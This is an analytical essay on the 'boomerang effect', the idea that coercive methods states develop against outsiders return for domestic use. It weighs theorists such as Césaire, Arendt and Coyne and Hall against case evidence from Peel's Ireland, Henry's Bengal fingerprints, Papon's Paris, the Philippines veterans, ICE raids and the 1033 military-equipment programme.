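# How Tools Built for Foreign Enemies Come to Be Used at Home, and What This Means for AI

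## The boomerang claim and what counts as a case of it

The boomerang effect occurs when a state develops a coercive method or tool for use against outsiders and then uses it against its own population. In the late 1960s, for example, during the Vietnam War, US Army intelligence, which normally dealt with foreign armies and their spies, sent plainclothes soldiers to watch protest marches, campus meetings and civil rights groups inside the United States. A Senate committee later estimated that the Army had kept files on about 100,000 American civilians between the mid-1960s and 1971. Many of them had done nothing more than take part in lawful politics.

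The worry is much older than the name. In *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018), the economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall collect several early warnings. James Madison wrote in 1795 that war brings armies, debts and taxes, and widens the executive's discretion. Mark Twain, responding to the US occupation of the Philippines, imagined a "Great Republic" whose citizens had trampled on people abroad and so learned to put up with the same treatment at home. Twain's warning is closer to the boomerang claim because it describes people bringing home something they learned abroad, while Madison's is about how war in general expands the state. Neither man named a particular method or the people who would bring it back.

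### Césaire, Arendt and Foucault

The best-known early statement comes from Aimé Césaire, a poet and politician from Martinique. His pamphlet against colonialism first appeared in 1950 and was expanded in 1955, according to the imprint of a German edition, *Über den Kolonialismus* (2017). The 1955 text, *Discours sur le colonialisme*, twice uses the phrase "choc en retour", a return shock. Joan Pinkham's 1972 English translation, *Discourse on Colonialism*, translates it once as "reverse shock" and once as "boomerang effect", so the word "boomerang" comes partly from the translator.

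The two passages make different points. In one, about Nazism, the European middle classes are indignant to find secret police at work and the prisons filling, although they had tolerated such things as long as the victims were not Europeans. Césaire argues that what they cannot forgive Hitler is that he "applied to Europe colonialist procedures" previously kept for Algerian Arabs, Indian labourers and black Africans. The other passage follows a catalogue of French atrocities, including an officer's remark that he had heads cut off to drive away troubling thoughts. Here the boomerang is a change in the coloniser's character, because a person who gets used to treating others as animals turns into something like an animal himself.

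Césaire's account of cause and effect leaves a good deal out. He argues that each time the French public learns of a killing or a rape in the colonies and accepts it, the standard at home drops a little. But he identifies no officer, unit or manual that took colonial methods to Germany, and two of the three peoples he lists lived under French and British rule. His argument works only if Europe is treated as a single civilisation, as he treats it. He also quotes Carl Siger, who in 1907 recommended the colonies as a "safety valve" for violent energies that would run into prejudice at home. Siger started from a similar premise but drew the opposite conclusion, that violence sent abroad stays there. Both men assumed that Europeans could do things in the colonies that they could not do in Europe, but this assumption does not settle whether the methods return.

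The German-born political theorist Hannah Arendt published *The Origins of Totalitarianism* in 1951. In *Racism in the Theory Canon*, the international relations scholar Patricia Owens calls her the central theorist of the boomerang effect and quotes the key passage, in which Africa under the European scramble became "the most fertile soil" for the later Nazi elite because men there had seen how to turn peoples into races and make their own people masters. According to the abstract of a 1950 article that fed into the book, reproduced on the website Contemporary Thinkers, the two main political devices of imperial rule were race, discovered in South Africa, and bureaucracy, discovered in Algeria, Egypt and elsewhere. This account is more specific than Césaire's because it names the devices and the places where administrators came upon them.

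But Arendt did not think that Nazism was colonialism brought home. Owens stresses that Arendt saw a profound difference between the camps of the colonial wars, which served to control populations, and the gas chambers, which "did not benefit anybody". The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois took the opposite view, that Christian Europe had long practised every Nazi atrocity on people of colour. In a 1967 preface to the part of the book on antisemitism, Arendt warned against equating totalitarianism with the elements that went into it. She wrote that it would be a serious error to play down racism in the government of the American South, and a worse one to conclude that large parts of the United States had lived under totalitarian rule for a century.

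The term appears in a second preface of the same year, which introduces the part of the book on imperialism. Arendt mentions moral scruples and political apprehensions, among them the "much-feared boomerang effect upon the mother countries", to explain why Britain gave up India without resorting to massacre. In this account, statesmen foresaw the boomerang, and fear of it held them back. If she was right, some boomerang effects never happened because people at home expected them. She also saw a danger for the United States in secret services whose reach into domestic life had just come to light, and she tied this kind of "invisible government" to imperial politics. But Owens argues that she would not extend the boomerang to American race relations. She called imperialism the one great crime in which America had never been involved.

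The French philosopher Michel Foucault took up the idea in a 1976 lecture course at the Collège de France, published as a book in 1997. The Collège de France describes the course as a genealogy of state racism, traced through old narratives of conquest and race war. In one short passage, Foucault described techniques of power moving in both directions. He remarked that colonisation had carried European models to other continents and had also had a considerable boomerang effect on institutions and techniques of power in the West. Europeans brought colonial models back and could then practise something like colonisation on themselves.

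Foucault's explanation of Nazism relied on a source inside Europe. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt (2015), in *Introducing "Society Must Be Defended"*, quotes an earlier course in which Foucault argued that psychiatry gave rise to a new racism against a society's own "abnormal" members. In Foucault's account, Nazism then added this racism to the older ethnic kind. So one can believe that colonial techniques came back to Europe without believing that they produced fascism.

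These claims need separate evidence. Whether fascism was European colonialism turned inward depends on the history of German politics, antisemitism and the First World War, and on how much weight one gives to what was new about the death camps. The narrower claim, about techniques, is that a state came to use particular methods of watching and controlling people on its own population after developing them on outsiders. One can check this claim method by method, and it could still be true even if Césaire was completely wrong about Hitler. It is also the claim that is relevant to wiretaps, armoured vehicles and AI models.

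### Coyne and Hall's causal model

Coyne and Hall have worked out the claim about techniques in the most detail. They start from what they call coercive foreign intervention, in which a government uses its discretion to bring about an outcome in another society that some of its members do not want, and spends resources on deterring or suppressing resistance. Wars and occupations qualify, as does the coup that the CIA organised in Guatemala in 1954. An intervention counts whatever its motive and whether or not it succeeds. Preparing for one also counts, so a method that an agency develops for a foreign war that never happens can still be used at home.

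The first step is that governments face few constraints abroad. Constitutional rights protect citizens much more than they protect foreigners abroad. International law binds great powers only loosely, in part because they have a large say in writing and enforcing it. The United States invaded Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003 without United Nations authorisation, and faced no direct sanction for it. Officials working abroad can therefore try out curfews, censorship, bribery, surveillance or imprisonment on a scale that courts and voters would resist at home, and keep the methods that work.

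In the boomerang model, tools and methods tried out in a foreign intervention come home through people and equipment. The people involved learn skills, such as how to run a network of informers, and come to see practices they would once have found repugnant as the standard way to do the job. They later take posts in domestic agencies, or found or join firms that sell to those agencies, and they change the organisations they enter. Moves between government and industry are common. Of 108 three- and four-star officers who retired from the US forces between 2009 and 2011, 70 percent went to defence contractors or consultancies. Equipment brought home makes these skilled people more productive. The intervention also concentrates money and decisions in the national government, which weakens the local governments that might otherwise have acted as a check.

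Together these changes lower the cost of domestic control. Hall makes this argument about skills and technology gained abroad in the Independent Institute's *Perfecting Tyranny*, a short summary for general readers. Nobody has to intend the result. Once the trained staff and the machines exist, an official with a domestic problem has an option that used to be too expensive, too difficult or unknown.

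In this account, the scope of government grows, meaning the range of things it does to people. Its scale, meaning its budget and payroll, may not change. An agency with a flat budget can start reading private messages if reading them becomes cheap enough. Coyne and Hall complain that other economists measure scale because it is easy to measure. They point out that even a count of new pages of federal regulation would miss the change, since one short rule can matter more than a thousand trivial ones, so they use historical narrative instead.

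Coyne and Hall do not expect every method to return. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo by mutilation and murder, but Belgian institutions and public opinion kept those methods out of Belgium. They expect the return to be weaker where judges and voters believe in a limited state, though people can object only to what they can see. Covert methods should therefore return more easily than openly violent ones. They also expect a stronger return when the supposed enemy lives, or might live, among the home population, as in the Red Scare, the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and the war on terror. In the war on terror, the government had no reliable profile of a terrorist, so anyone might be one.

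The condition about visibility is hard to reconcile with Césaire's account, because his example was the return of the most brutal methods. The two are consistent only if the kind of institutions that kept Leopold's methods out of Belgium had already broken down in Germany.

The model's obvious weakness as social science is that it can accommodate almost any history. The return may take decades and may be large, small or nil, and reversal is possible but difficult. Crises and new technology can also enlarge the state without any foreign intervention, and they often coincide with one, as when the attacks of September 2001 led to both foreign wars and fear at home. Coyne and Hall say that their four case studies, on surveillance, police militarisation, drones and torture, illustrate and interpret the theory but do not test it. They chose the cases for their contemporary relevance, so they began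 with practices already present in the United States and looked backwards for a foreign origin. This procedure will find methods that returned, but it cannot show how often methods stay abroad.

### Four tests for a strict case

A stricter definition removes some of this slack. An episode counts as a boomerang in the strict sense if it meets four tests:

1. A state developed the capability, or substantially refined it, for use against outsiders.
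2. A traceable route brought it home.
3. Officials used it to coerce or watch the home population.
4. Without the foreign use, domestic use would have come later, been smaller or taken a different form.

The word "outsiders" is hard to define by territory. Arendt notes, for example, that France long regarded Algeria as no less French than the département de la Seine. A workable definition is people whom a state rules or targets without giving them the protections its full citizens enjoy, wherever they live. The phrase "substantially refined" is included because methods have often moved back and forth, as Foucault's remark implies, and some scholars dispute the direction of travel altogether.

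A traceable route means evidence that a particular person, object, body of data or company moved from the foreign setting to the domestic one. Resemblance is not enough, since two police forces may both use informers just because informers are useful. Césaire's account of Nazism meets this standard poorly, while Arendt's at least suggests a route, through men who had been in Africa and brought back what they had seen there.

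The counterfactual in the last test is the hardest part to establish, and most popular accounts skip it. If countries with no colonies or foreign wars adopted the same method at about the same time, a common cause such as a new technology is the better explanation. The case for a boomerang is also weaker if domestic agencies had nearly perfected the method themselves. The Army's files on civilians show the difficulty. The Army was plainly watching the home population, but the FBI was watching many of the same movements, so it is hard to know how much less surveillance there would have been if the Army had stayed out. The answer will often be a matter of degree, which is why the test allows for "later" and "smaller" as well as "never".

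These tests separate the boomerang from function creep, the general term for any widening of a tool's use beyond its first purpose. The US government created Social Security numbers in the 1930s to record workers' earnings, and banks, hospitals and tax offices later turned them into something close to a national identity number. This is function creep but not a boomerang, because the numbers were meant for domestic use from the start. Every strict boomerang also involves some widening of use, but the tool was developed under rules that gave its targets little protection and then used on people who were supposed to have more. Its design may never have included the safeguards that a domestic project would have needed from the start.

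Harmless civilian spin-offs fall outside the definition for a different reason. The US military built the satellite navigation system GPS for its own forces, and the route from there to a driver's phone is easy to trace, but using GPS to find a restaurant coerces nobody. If a police officer attaches a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, the state is using the same satellites to watch a resident, and that use becomes a candidate case. Because the definition applies to uses, a technology can have some that qualify and others that don't.

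### Four transfer routes

A transfer route is the means by which a capability moves from foreign to domestic use. The four main routes are people, equipment, data and suppliers. Soldiers, colonial officials and advisers come home and take jobs where their experience is useful. Governments give police forces surplus military equipment or help them buy it. Intelligence agencies collect communications for a foreign purpose, and officials later search them for information about citizens. Companies that built a product for an army or spy agency look for more customers and sell it to police departments.

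Coyne and Hall's model covers people and equipment well, and it touches on suppliers in its account of retired officers who join private firms, but it does not treat data as a separate channel. Officials can search a database that already holds citizens' messages without teaching anyone a new skill or delivering any equipment, and the people affected will probably never learn of it. The political obstacle in the model is a public that notices and objects, and that obstacle is weakest when the tool is data.

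The routes also leave different kinds of evidence. Careers show up in personnel records and memoirs, equipment in transfer inventories, and commercial sales in contracts and marketing material. Searches of intelligence data leave logs, but these are mostly secret, so the public tends to learn about the searches from court rulings, inspectors and leaks. A well-documented route is therefore not necessarily the most important one. The routes also often combine. When a veteran joins a company and sells his former colleagues' equipment to the police, it can be impossible to tell which route was responsible for the equipment's use at home.

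## Officials and veterans who bring methods home

People usually bring a method home in four steps. An officer learns it in a colony or a war zone, where the people it is used on have few legal protections. He then takes a post at home with enough authority to change how an agency works. He or the politicians above him decide that some group of residents is a danger like the one he faced abroad. Then he uses the method on them. The sociologist Julian Go calls such people "imperial importers", which a review of his book *Policing Empires* explains as veterans who went on to lead police forces. According to *Imperialism abroad, policing at home fundamentally connected, says researcher* (Steimer, 2023), Go treats the third step as the trigger, with police forces turning to colonial methods when they perceive a racialised threat. This would explain why militarisation comes in waves.

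Personnel files and letters of appointment can usually prove the first two steps, and speeches or newspapers often document the third. The last step is harder to prove because it requires evidence that the man used at home what he had learned abroad, rather than something he had read about or found his new colleagues already doing.

### Peel, Ireland and the London police

Robert Peel was Chief Secretary for Ireland from 1812 to 1818, when the army did much of the policing there. In 1814 he created the Peace Preservation Force, armed men whom the government in Dublin could send into a disturbed district at the district's expense. As Home Secretary in 1829, he persuaded Parliament to set up the London Metropolitan Police. Go argues in *The Colonial Origins of Policing* (2023) that Peel modelled the London force on a colonial counter-insurgency force, the Irish Constabulary. On this view, Peel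 brought back from Ireland a model of full-time, uniformed police who answered to the central government instead of to parishes and magistrates.

The historian Wilbur Miller, reviewing Go's *Policing Empires* in 2025, agrees that Peel and his first two commissioners all had direct experience of Ireland. But the dates weaken the strong version of the claim that the London police followed an Irish model. Parliament merged Ireland's county forces into a single Irish Constabulary only in 1836, seven years after the London police began work, so the model must have been the force of 1814 or the county constabularies of 1822. Irish policemen also carried firearms and lived in barracks, while London constables walked a beat with a truncheon and wore blue coats so that nobody would take them for soldiers. Higate (2025), in another review of *Policing Empires*, describes the London police as a "tempered"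 version of the colonial approach.

Go answers that the civil style was a performance to win legitimacy. That may be true, but it makes his claim of a colonial model hard to test. If similarities to the Irish police are evidence of that model, and differences are evidence that Peel was hiding it, no evidence about uniforms or weapons could count against the claim.

Go quotes many contemporaries who feared Irish migrants as a criminal class. Miller thinks that the government had more to fear from English workers, who were then allied with the middle classes in demanding the vote, and that politics may have mattered more than race. London also had models closer to home. Glasgow had a paid police force from 1800, and Paris put uniformed officers on its streets in March 1829, some months before London did. London would probably have had a police force within a few years even if Peel had never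 seen Ireland. Ireland gave him practice in running a police force and, perhaps, the confidence to put London's under central control.

New York modeled its police on London's in the 1840s, and Go counts this as indirect colonial influence, while conceding that the New Yorkers did not mean to imitate a colonial force. Miller finds this far-fetched. Nativists did create an armed, uniformed force to control the Irish in 1844, but voters removed them from office within a year, and the police that followed at first had neither uniforms nor weapons. He sees the nativ­ists' force as a product of domestic ethnic prejudice. He finds a more direct colonial link in the South, where the slave patrols that preceded city police in places like Savannah had come from the British Caribbean.

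### Fingerprints from Bengal to Scotland Yard

Edward Henry's case is much better documented. Henry became inspector-general of police in Bengal in 1891. British officials there often could not tell whether a man was who he claimed to be, and they could experiment without consulting voters. William Herschel, a magistrate, had taken a contractor's handprint in 1858, and by 1877 he was fingerprinting pensioners and prisoners. A print could confirm an identity a clerk already suspected, but it was little use against a man who gave a false name, because the clerk would have had to search thousands of cards.

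Henry's office solved this filing problem in the mid-1890s. Two Indian subordinates, Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose, did much of the work, though the system took Henry's name. It begins by asking only which fingers have a whorl, a pattern in which the ridges form circles or spirals. The clerk numbers the fingers from 1, the right thumb, to 10, the left little finger, and takes them in pairs. A whorl on either finger of the first pair scores 16, and in the later pairs 8, 4, 2 and 1. Any other pattern scores nothing. The clerk then computes

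(1 + total for even-numbered fingers) / (1 + total for odd-numbered fingers).

The numerator and denominator can each be any whole number from 1 to 32, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 pigeonholes. The prints of someone with whorls only on the right thumb and right index finger go into 17/17. Clerks split the crowded pigeonholes by finer details, so they could search a single small bundle instead of the whole collection.

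The government of India adopted the system in 1897. Henry explained it to a Home Office committee in London in 1900 and published a manual the same year. In 1901 he moved to Scotland Yard as assistant commissioner and opened its Fingerprint Bureau, and in 1903 he became head of the Metropolitan Police. The committee's report, the manual and Henry's appointment together show who brought the method to Britain, when, and exactly what it was. No other case has evidence this good for the last step.

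The evidence that Britain needed Bengal to adopt fingerprinting is weaker. Scotland Yard was already keeping some fingerprints alongside body measurements in the 1890s. In Argentina, an independent country by then, the police official Juan Vucetich devised his own classification system in 1891, and the police used a fingerprint to solve a murder the next year. Britain would have adopted fingerprinting anyway, but Bengal brought it sooner and determined its form. The case also fits Go's third step loosely at best, because the British police used the files against habitual criminals and could see their value without comparing those criminals to colonial rebels.

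### Maurice Papon and October 1961

Maurice Papon's career is the most violent example of this route. He was a senior official in Constantine, in eastern Algeria, from 1956 to 1958, during the war between France and the National Liberation Front (FLN). In his region, the army interned suspects without trial, moved villagers into camps and tortured prisoners. In March 1958 the government made him prefect of police in Paris, where the FLN was raising money among Algerian workers and attacking policemen.

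Papon brought over institutions as well as attitudes. He set up an office for Algerian affairs with staff from the army's administrative service in Algeria, which had combined welfare work with intelligence. He also had a force of Algerian auxiliaries, the counterpart of the locally recruited troops known as harkis, under an army captain who had served in Algeria. The police rounded up large numbers of Algerians and held many of them in an internment centre at Vincennes. The evidence for the link to Algeria is the appointments of these men and the prefecture's papers, which the historians Jim House and Neil MacMaster used for their book *Paris 1961* (2006).

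On 5 October 1961, after the FLN had killed about a dozen policemen in a few weeks, the prefecture announced a night curfew for Algerians. Papon had told officers at a colleague's funeral that they would give back ten blows for every one they received. On 17 October more than 20,000 unarmed Algerians answered the FLN's call to march against the curfew. The police arrested over 11,000 of them and held them in sports halls and exhibition grounds. Officers beat and shot demonstrators and threw some into the Seine.

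The authorities admitted to three deaths at the time. A government review in 1998 concluded that about thirty people may have died. House and MacMaster count more than 120 deaths over September and October, and Jean-Luc Einaudi, whose research reopened the subject in 1991, estimated around 200. Papon sued Einaudi for writing that police acting on Papon's orders had committed a massacre, and lost in 1999.

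Each step here is documented, but the Paris police had used some of these methods before Papon took command. The city had a special police brigade for North Africans between the wars. Its police rounded up Jews in 1942 and held thousands of them in an indoor cycling stadium, and they shot Algerian marchers dead on 14 July 1953, five years before Papon became prefect. He was already the prefecture's secretary-general in 1953, and during the German occupation he had helped to organise the deportation of Jews from Bordeaux. The auxiliary force and the Algerian affairs office clearly came from Algeria, but mass arrest and the readiness to kill demonstrators also had a history in mainland France, so not all of that night can be traced back to Constantine. Arendt's remark about Algeria also raises the problem that the victims were legally French. They count as outsiders because of how the state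 treated them on both sides of the Mediterranean.

### The Philippines campaign: Vollmer and Van Deman

The American counterpart begins in 1898, when the United States took the Philippines from Spain and then fought the Filipinos who had already declared independence. August Vollmer served there as a volunteer, then became town marshal of Berkeley, California, in 1905 and its police chief in 1909. Police officers still call him the father of modern policing. In *The Racist Origins of U.S. Policing*, a 2020 essay republished by Majalla, Go argues that Vollmer brought home pin mapping, mobile squads, police intelligence units and training academies. In pin mapping, police mark each crime on a map and send men where the pins cluster. The army had used it to find insurgent camps in central Luzon. Go traces the mobile squads, first on bicycles and later in cars, to the small units that hunted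 guerrillas.

Go has good evidence for the third step of the route, and Vollmer is an almost pure example of it. His supporters in Berkeley argued that a man who had fought Filipino guerrillas was the right one to deal with Chinese gangsters, and he began with raids on Chinese gambling houses. Before one raid he told his men that concentration of force mattered in military science and would matter in their work. He called pin mapping "the art of making war on the map".

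It is less clear what Vollmer did in the Philippines. In a talk adapted as *The Colonial Origins of the UChicago Police* (2023), Go says that the army hand-picked him for an elite counter-insurgency unit assigned to capture rebel leaders. John MacDonald, defending Vollmer in City Journal, replies that he spent only one year in the islands, mostly on a gunboat, and that neither major biography treats his service as a main motive for his police career. MacDonald also finds no evidence that Vollmer played a large role in policing Manila. However, The American Interest's *August Vollmer* (2020), a review of the more recent of those biographies, mentions that he took on police duties after the fighting. If Vollmer arrived in 1898 and stayed a year, he left before the Filipino army switched to guerrilla warfare in November 1899, and most of the methods on Go's list belong to that later phase.

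The inventions are also older than Go suggests. French statisticians were publishing maps of crime in 1829, and New York had a police bicycle squad in 1895, three years before any American soldier landed in Manila. MacDonald accepts that Vollmer used crime maps in a military-like way and that, during his year as police chief in Los Angeles, Vollmer turned to what he called "war fighting". So the two sides disagree less than their tone implies. Vollmer thought like a soldier about where to put his men, but the evidence doesn't strongly support the claim that he learned this from colonial war in particular and wouldn't have done it otherwise.

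Vollmer took an interest in colonial police later in life. The Metropole's *On August Vollmer's 1935 Crime and State Police* (2022) quotes a passage in which he notes that the United States had used foreign state police as a model for policing its islands, and names the constabulary in the Philippines. That passage describes a model taken to the colonies rather than one brought home. For an example of the latter, the Transnational Institute's *Dismantling the Imperial Boomerang* repeats the sociologist Alex Vitale's claim that the Pennsylvania State Police, founded in 1905, copied the Philippine Constabulary. Other accounts say it was modeled on the Royal Irish Constabulary, which was also a colonial force, but the two can't both have been the decisive model.

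Ralph Van Deman is a stronger case, and Coyne and Hall open their history of American surveillance with him. As a young officer in Manila from 1901, he worked in the army's Division of Military Information, which used paid informers and kept card files on the loyalties, property and relatives of prominent Filipinos. In May 1917, a month after the United States entered the First World War, he persuaded the War Department to set up a military intelligence section and took charge of it. The section watched socialists, labour organisers, German Americans and Black newspapers, with help from the roughly 250,000 civilian volunteers of the American Protective League. After he retired in 1929, he kept a private archive at his San Diego home on suspected subversives and exchanged information with the army, the police and the FBI.

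Van Deman ran the same kind of operation in the Philippines and in the United States, and files survive from both. Alfred McCoy, the historian who has done most to establish the link, sees the Philippines as the place where the American surveillance state began. But fourteen years passed between the two jobs, which leaves room for other influences. In 1917 Van Deman took advice from Claude Dansey, a British liaison officer, and organized his section along British lines. Every major power in the First World War spied on its own citizens, including those with no recent colonial campaign to learn from. The army would almost certainly have done some domestic spying in 1917 without Van Deman, but it might well have started later and on a smaller scale, because he kept pressing for an intelligence service when his superiors saw no need for one.

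### Go's comparison of police departments

Individual careers may be exceptions, so Go's *The Imperial Origins of American Policing* (American Journal of Sociology, 2020) compares city police departments in the early twentieth century, using both statistics and the histories of particular forces. Go examines why departments adopted a group of tactical and organisational changes that he classes as militarisation, such as mounted and mobile units, pin maps, military drill and training schools. He attributes the changes to veterans of America's colonial and military service who brought the templates home, and to the parallel that they and their backers drew between colonial subjects and racial minorities in their own cities.

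Two of the men he describes as bringing military methods home ran Philadelphia's police. James Robinson, a veteran who became police chief in 1912, trained his men with army drill and wrote a patrolman's manual like the army's manual for soldiers. His force then arrested African Americans at disproportionate rates. Smedley Butler, a Marine general who had served in the Philippines, Haiti and Nicaragua, among other places, took over the city's police in the 1920s. He set up military-style checkpoints and sent armed mobile units on hundreds of raids.

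With this design, it is hard to separate the effect of hiring a veteran from the effect of the city's reasons for hiring one. Berkeley's leading citizens backed Vollmer because he had fought guerrillas and they wanted the Chinese gambling houses closed. Any energetic chief might have carried out the raids they wanted. If anxious cities were more likely both to hire veterans and to adopt harsher methods, the two would be correlated even if the veterans had brought no methods home.

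A high score on this measure also means only that a department borrowed from the military, not that it borrowed from the colonial part of it. Any army teaches drill, manuals and officer training, and Go himself traces the police academies to the Army War College, which was in Washington. MacDonald similarly says that the real military influence on Vollmer lay in recruitment, drilling and command structure. The cities also weren't independent of each other. Vollmer advised departments around the country, so a method could spread by imitation to chiefs who had never left the United States.

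The most brutal method on Go's list is the "water cure", which meant forcing water down a suspect's throat. Government reports in the first decade of the twentieth century found that police in some Midwestern cities were using it, as American soldiers had on prisoners in the Philippines. The timing suggests a connection, but nobody has identified the officers or shown that they had served in the Philippines. Without a traceable route, this remains a resemblance.

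### Veterans in the ranks

The Second World War is a good test of whether military service alone changes policing, because far more policemen and future policemen served in it than in other wars. The historian Stuart Schrader examined the period in *Cops at War* (2021). Many officers enlisted, and many veterans joined the police after 1945. During the war, chiefs who had lost men to the army looked for ways to make smaller forces work better. He finds that military-style discipline and training became part of ordinary police routine, and that professional standards spread more evenly across the country. The army also drew on police expertise. Schrader does not call this militarisation in the present sense, but he thinks later militarisation built on it. The methods veterans bring home evidently depend on which war they fought in and what they did there.

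About 19 percent of American police officers are veterans, compared with 6 percent of the population, according to census figures in The Marshall Project's *When Warriors Put On the Badge* (2017). The investigation also quotes an official guide's warning that officers returning from combat might confuse civilian crime with military situations and so misuse force. Several researchers have since looked for this effect.

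*Does military veteran status and deployment history impact officer involved shootings* (Reingle Gonzalez, Bishopp and colleagues, 2019) uses ten years of Dallas police records, along with military discharge papers, to compare officers who had been involved in a shooting with officers of the same sex who never had, 516 in all. The odds of having been in a shooting were 1.94 times as high for veterans who had never deployed as for officers with no military service, and 2.9 times as high for veterans who had deployed. In a published reply, two researchers at RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, objected that the study looked at job and military status but left out many other things that put an officer at risk of a shooting, and that even by its own account most of the shootings were probably justified. The result for veterans who never deployed is also hard to explain by the boomerang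 claim, since these officers could not have brought anything back from a foreign war.

By contrast, a later study of the same department, *An exploration of use of force among law enforcement officers with military service* (2024), used Dallas records of force from 2020 and found that officers with military experience did not have statistically higher odds of using it. Both results can be right, because shootings are rare and depend heavily on an officer's assignment, while the 2020 records cover everything from a raised voice upwards. Outside Dallas the evidence is cruder. The Marshall Project's *Police With Military Experience More Likely to Shoot* (2018) reports that officers with military experience in Boston and Miami were more likely to face a complaint about force, and that veterans were involved in a third of 35 fatal police shootings in Albuquerque between 2010 and 2014. Whether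 veterans were overrepresented in those shootings depends on their share of Albuquerque's own force, not on the national figure of 19 percent.

None of these studies really tests the route that Henry and Van Deman took. They examine whether patrol officers who have been soldiers are quicker to use force. Henry did not need to deal with suspects himself to change British policing, because he could set up a new bureau and tell everyone else to use it. To find out whether people bring methods home, researchers should study those who write the manuals and plan the operations.

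### Immigration enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The most recent claim of a boomerang concerns US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). On 30 September 2025, hundreds of federal officers raided a 130-unit apartment block in Chicago. Phenomenal World's *Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes agents with rifles descending on ropes from a Black Hawk helicopter, throwing stun grenades, kicking in doors and holding residents in zip ties, some for hours. They made 37 arrests. The stated target was Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that the government had designated a foreign terrorist organisation that February. Harvard Kennedy School's *A discussion with Julian Go* connects Go's work on empire with such raids and with sending troops into American cities.

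Reason's *ICE Is Bringing Military Occupation and Recruitment Tactics to America* (2026) argues that hiring veterans militarises ICE, an agency that deals with civilians. Veterans suit ICE because they know firearms, reconnaissance and tactical operations and may already have security clearances. ICE says it "seeks out America's veterans", which is evidence of a recruitment policy but doesn't show how many veterans the agency employs.

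ICE has grown so much that any older figure for its share of veterans is a poor guide. DW's *How are ICE agents recruited, and who are they?* (2026) reports that the number of agents rose 120 percent in the first year of Donald Trump's second term. The R Street Institute's *Understanding Federal Law Enforcement in the United States Part 3* gives official totals showing growth from roughly 10,000 officers and agents to more than 22,000, so at least 12,000 of them, or about 55 percent, were new. A share calculated before the expansion describes less than half of the present force, and a share among the recruits alone would leave out most of their commanders.

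If the right figure were 30 percent, it would be well above the 19 percent for police in general, and it would show that ICE draws heavily on people with military training. It would not show that they had learned to raid apartment blocks in Iraq or Afghanistan, since many veterans spent their service repairing trucks or managing supplies. Nor would it show that the methods used in the Chicago raid came from them. American police have had SWAT teams since the 1960s, and the Border Patrol has had a tactical unit since 1984, so the planners could have taken every one of those methods from domestic practice. A low figure wouldn't refute the claim either, because one former special forces officer in charge of planning could matter more than several thousand veterans in desk jobs.

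There is therefore good evidence for the claim's third step, that officials describe a group of residents as a foreign enemy, but very little so far for the fourth. It would help to have the names and service histories of the people who planned the raid, the training material they used, and any earlier operation they took as a template. The Chicago raid looks like a military operation and may well derive from one, but without this evidence that connection is a guess.

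## Military equipment in police hands

The Black Hawk helicopter in the Chicago raid is easier to trace than the training of the agents who slid out of it on ropes. The US Army commissioned the Black Hawk in the 1970s to carry soldiers into battle, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) later got some from the Army. Much military hardware reaches police in a similar way. During a war, the army orders a machine in large numbers, and manufacturers expand to build it. When the fighting winds down, the army has stock it no longer needs and the manufacturers have lost their main customer. A transfer or grant scheme then makes the machine cheap for police forces, which train officers on it and find occasions to use it.

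The mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle, or MRAP, followed this path closely. *Agency Correlates of Police Militarization* (Burkhardt and Baker 2019) describes it as a vehicle designed to withstand explosions in occupied Iraq and Afghanistan. From 2007 the Pentagon bought more than 20,000 of them, at several hundred thousand dollars each. American troops left Iraq in 2011, and by April 2014 American police had received more than 600 MRAPs. A sheriff had to pay only for delivery and upkeep, so even one who could never have persuaded the county to buy an MRAP could get one. Manufacturers were already selling armoured trucks made for police, and federal grants helped to pay for them, so police would probably have had some armoured vehicles without the wars, though fewer.

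### The 1033 programme

The police got their MRAPs through the 1033 programme, named after a section of the defence authorisation act for 1997. Congress first allowed such transfers in the act for 1990 and 1991, mainly to help with drug enforcement, and made them permanent in the 1997 act. The current law lets the Secretary of Defense give law enforcement agencies property that the military no longer needs, including small arms and ammunition. Agencies get preference if they want the property for work against drugs or terrorism, for border security or for disasters.

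Federal, state, local and tribal agencies can apply for military equipment if enforcing the law is their main job and their officers can make arrests. An agency enrols through a coordinator appointed by its state's governor, then asks for particular items and explains why it needs them. The coordinator and the Pentagon's Law Enforcement Support Office (LESO) approve or refuse each request. In Wisconsin, according to Wisconsin Emergency Management's *Law Enforcement Support Office (LESO) Program*, the number of officers in an agency's budget limits how much equipment it can have.

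According to the Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO Public Information*, more than 8,800 agencies have enrolled, and LESO has transferred property that originally cost the military $8.4 billion, including $164 million worth in fiscal year 2025. The dollar figures overstate the value of worn equipment because they use its original cost, and they include a lot of clothing, tools and office supplies. Small arms make up less than 2 percent of what LESO has transferred and tactical vehicles less than 1 percent, but these percentages appear to be based on the number of items rather than their cost.

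Ordinary goods become the property of the police. Weapons, tactical vehicles and other "controlled" items have traditionally been loans, which the agency must return when it no longer needs them. The agency's local governing body has to approve a request for controlled items, and the agency must certify that it has rules for training, use and auditing. Presidents and Congress have changed the list of permitted items several times:

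| Date | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Barack Obama's order 13688 | Led to a ban on tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers, bayonets, armed aircraft and guns of .50 calibre or more |
| Late 2015 | Defence act for 2016 | Put local approval and the certification of training into law |
| August 2017 | Donald Trump's order 13809 | Revoked Obama's order; tracked vehicles and bayonets became available again |
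| January 2021 | Defence act for 2021 | Banned bayonets, most grenades, armed tracked vehicles and armed drones; required training in de-escalation |
| May 2022 | Joe Biden's order 14074 | Banned silencers and limited armoured vehicles to uses such as hostage rescue, terrorism and disasters |
| January 2025 | Trump's order 14148 | Revoked Biden's order |
| April 2025 | Trump's order 14288 | Told the Pentagon and the Justice Department to provide more surplus equipment |

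The restrictions affected less equipment than one might expect from the political argument about them. Pentagon policy already prohibited most of what Obama banned. LESO recalled 126 tracked vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623 bayonets, and had them all back by April 2016. Biden's order led to the return of 240 silencers. Police could still get rifles and wheeled armoured vehicles under both presidents, though with more paperwork. The rules Congress wrote into law have lasted, but each president's order was revoked soon after the other party took the White House.

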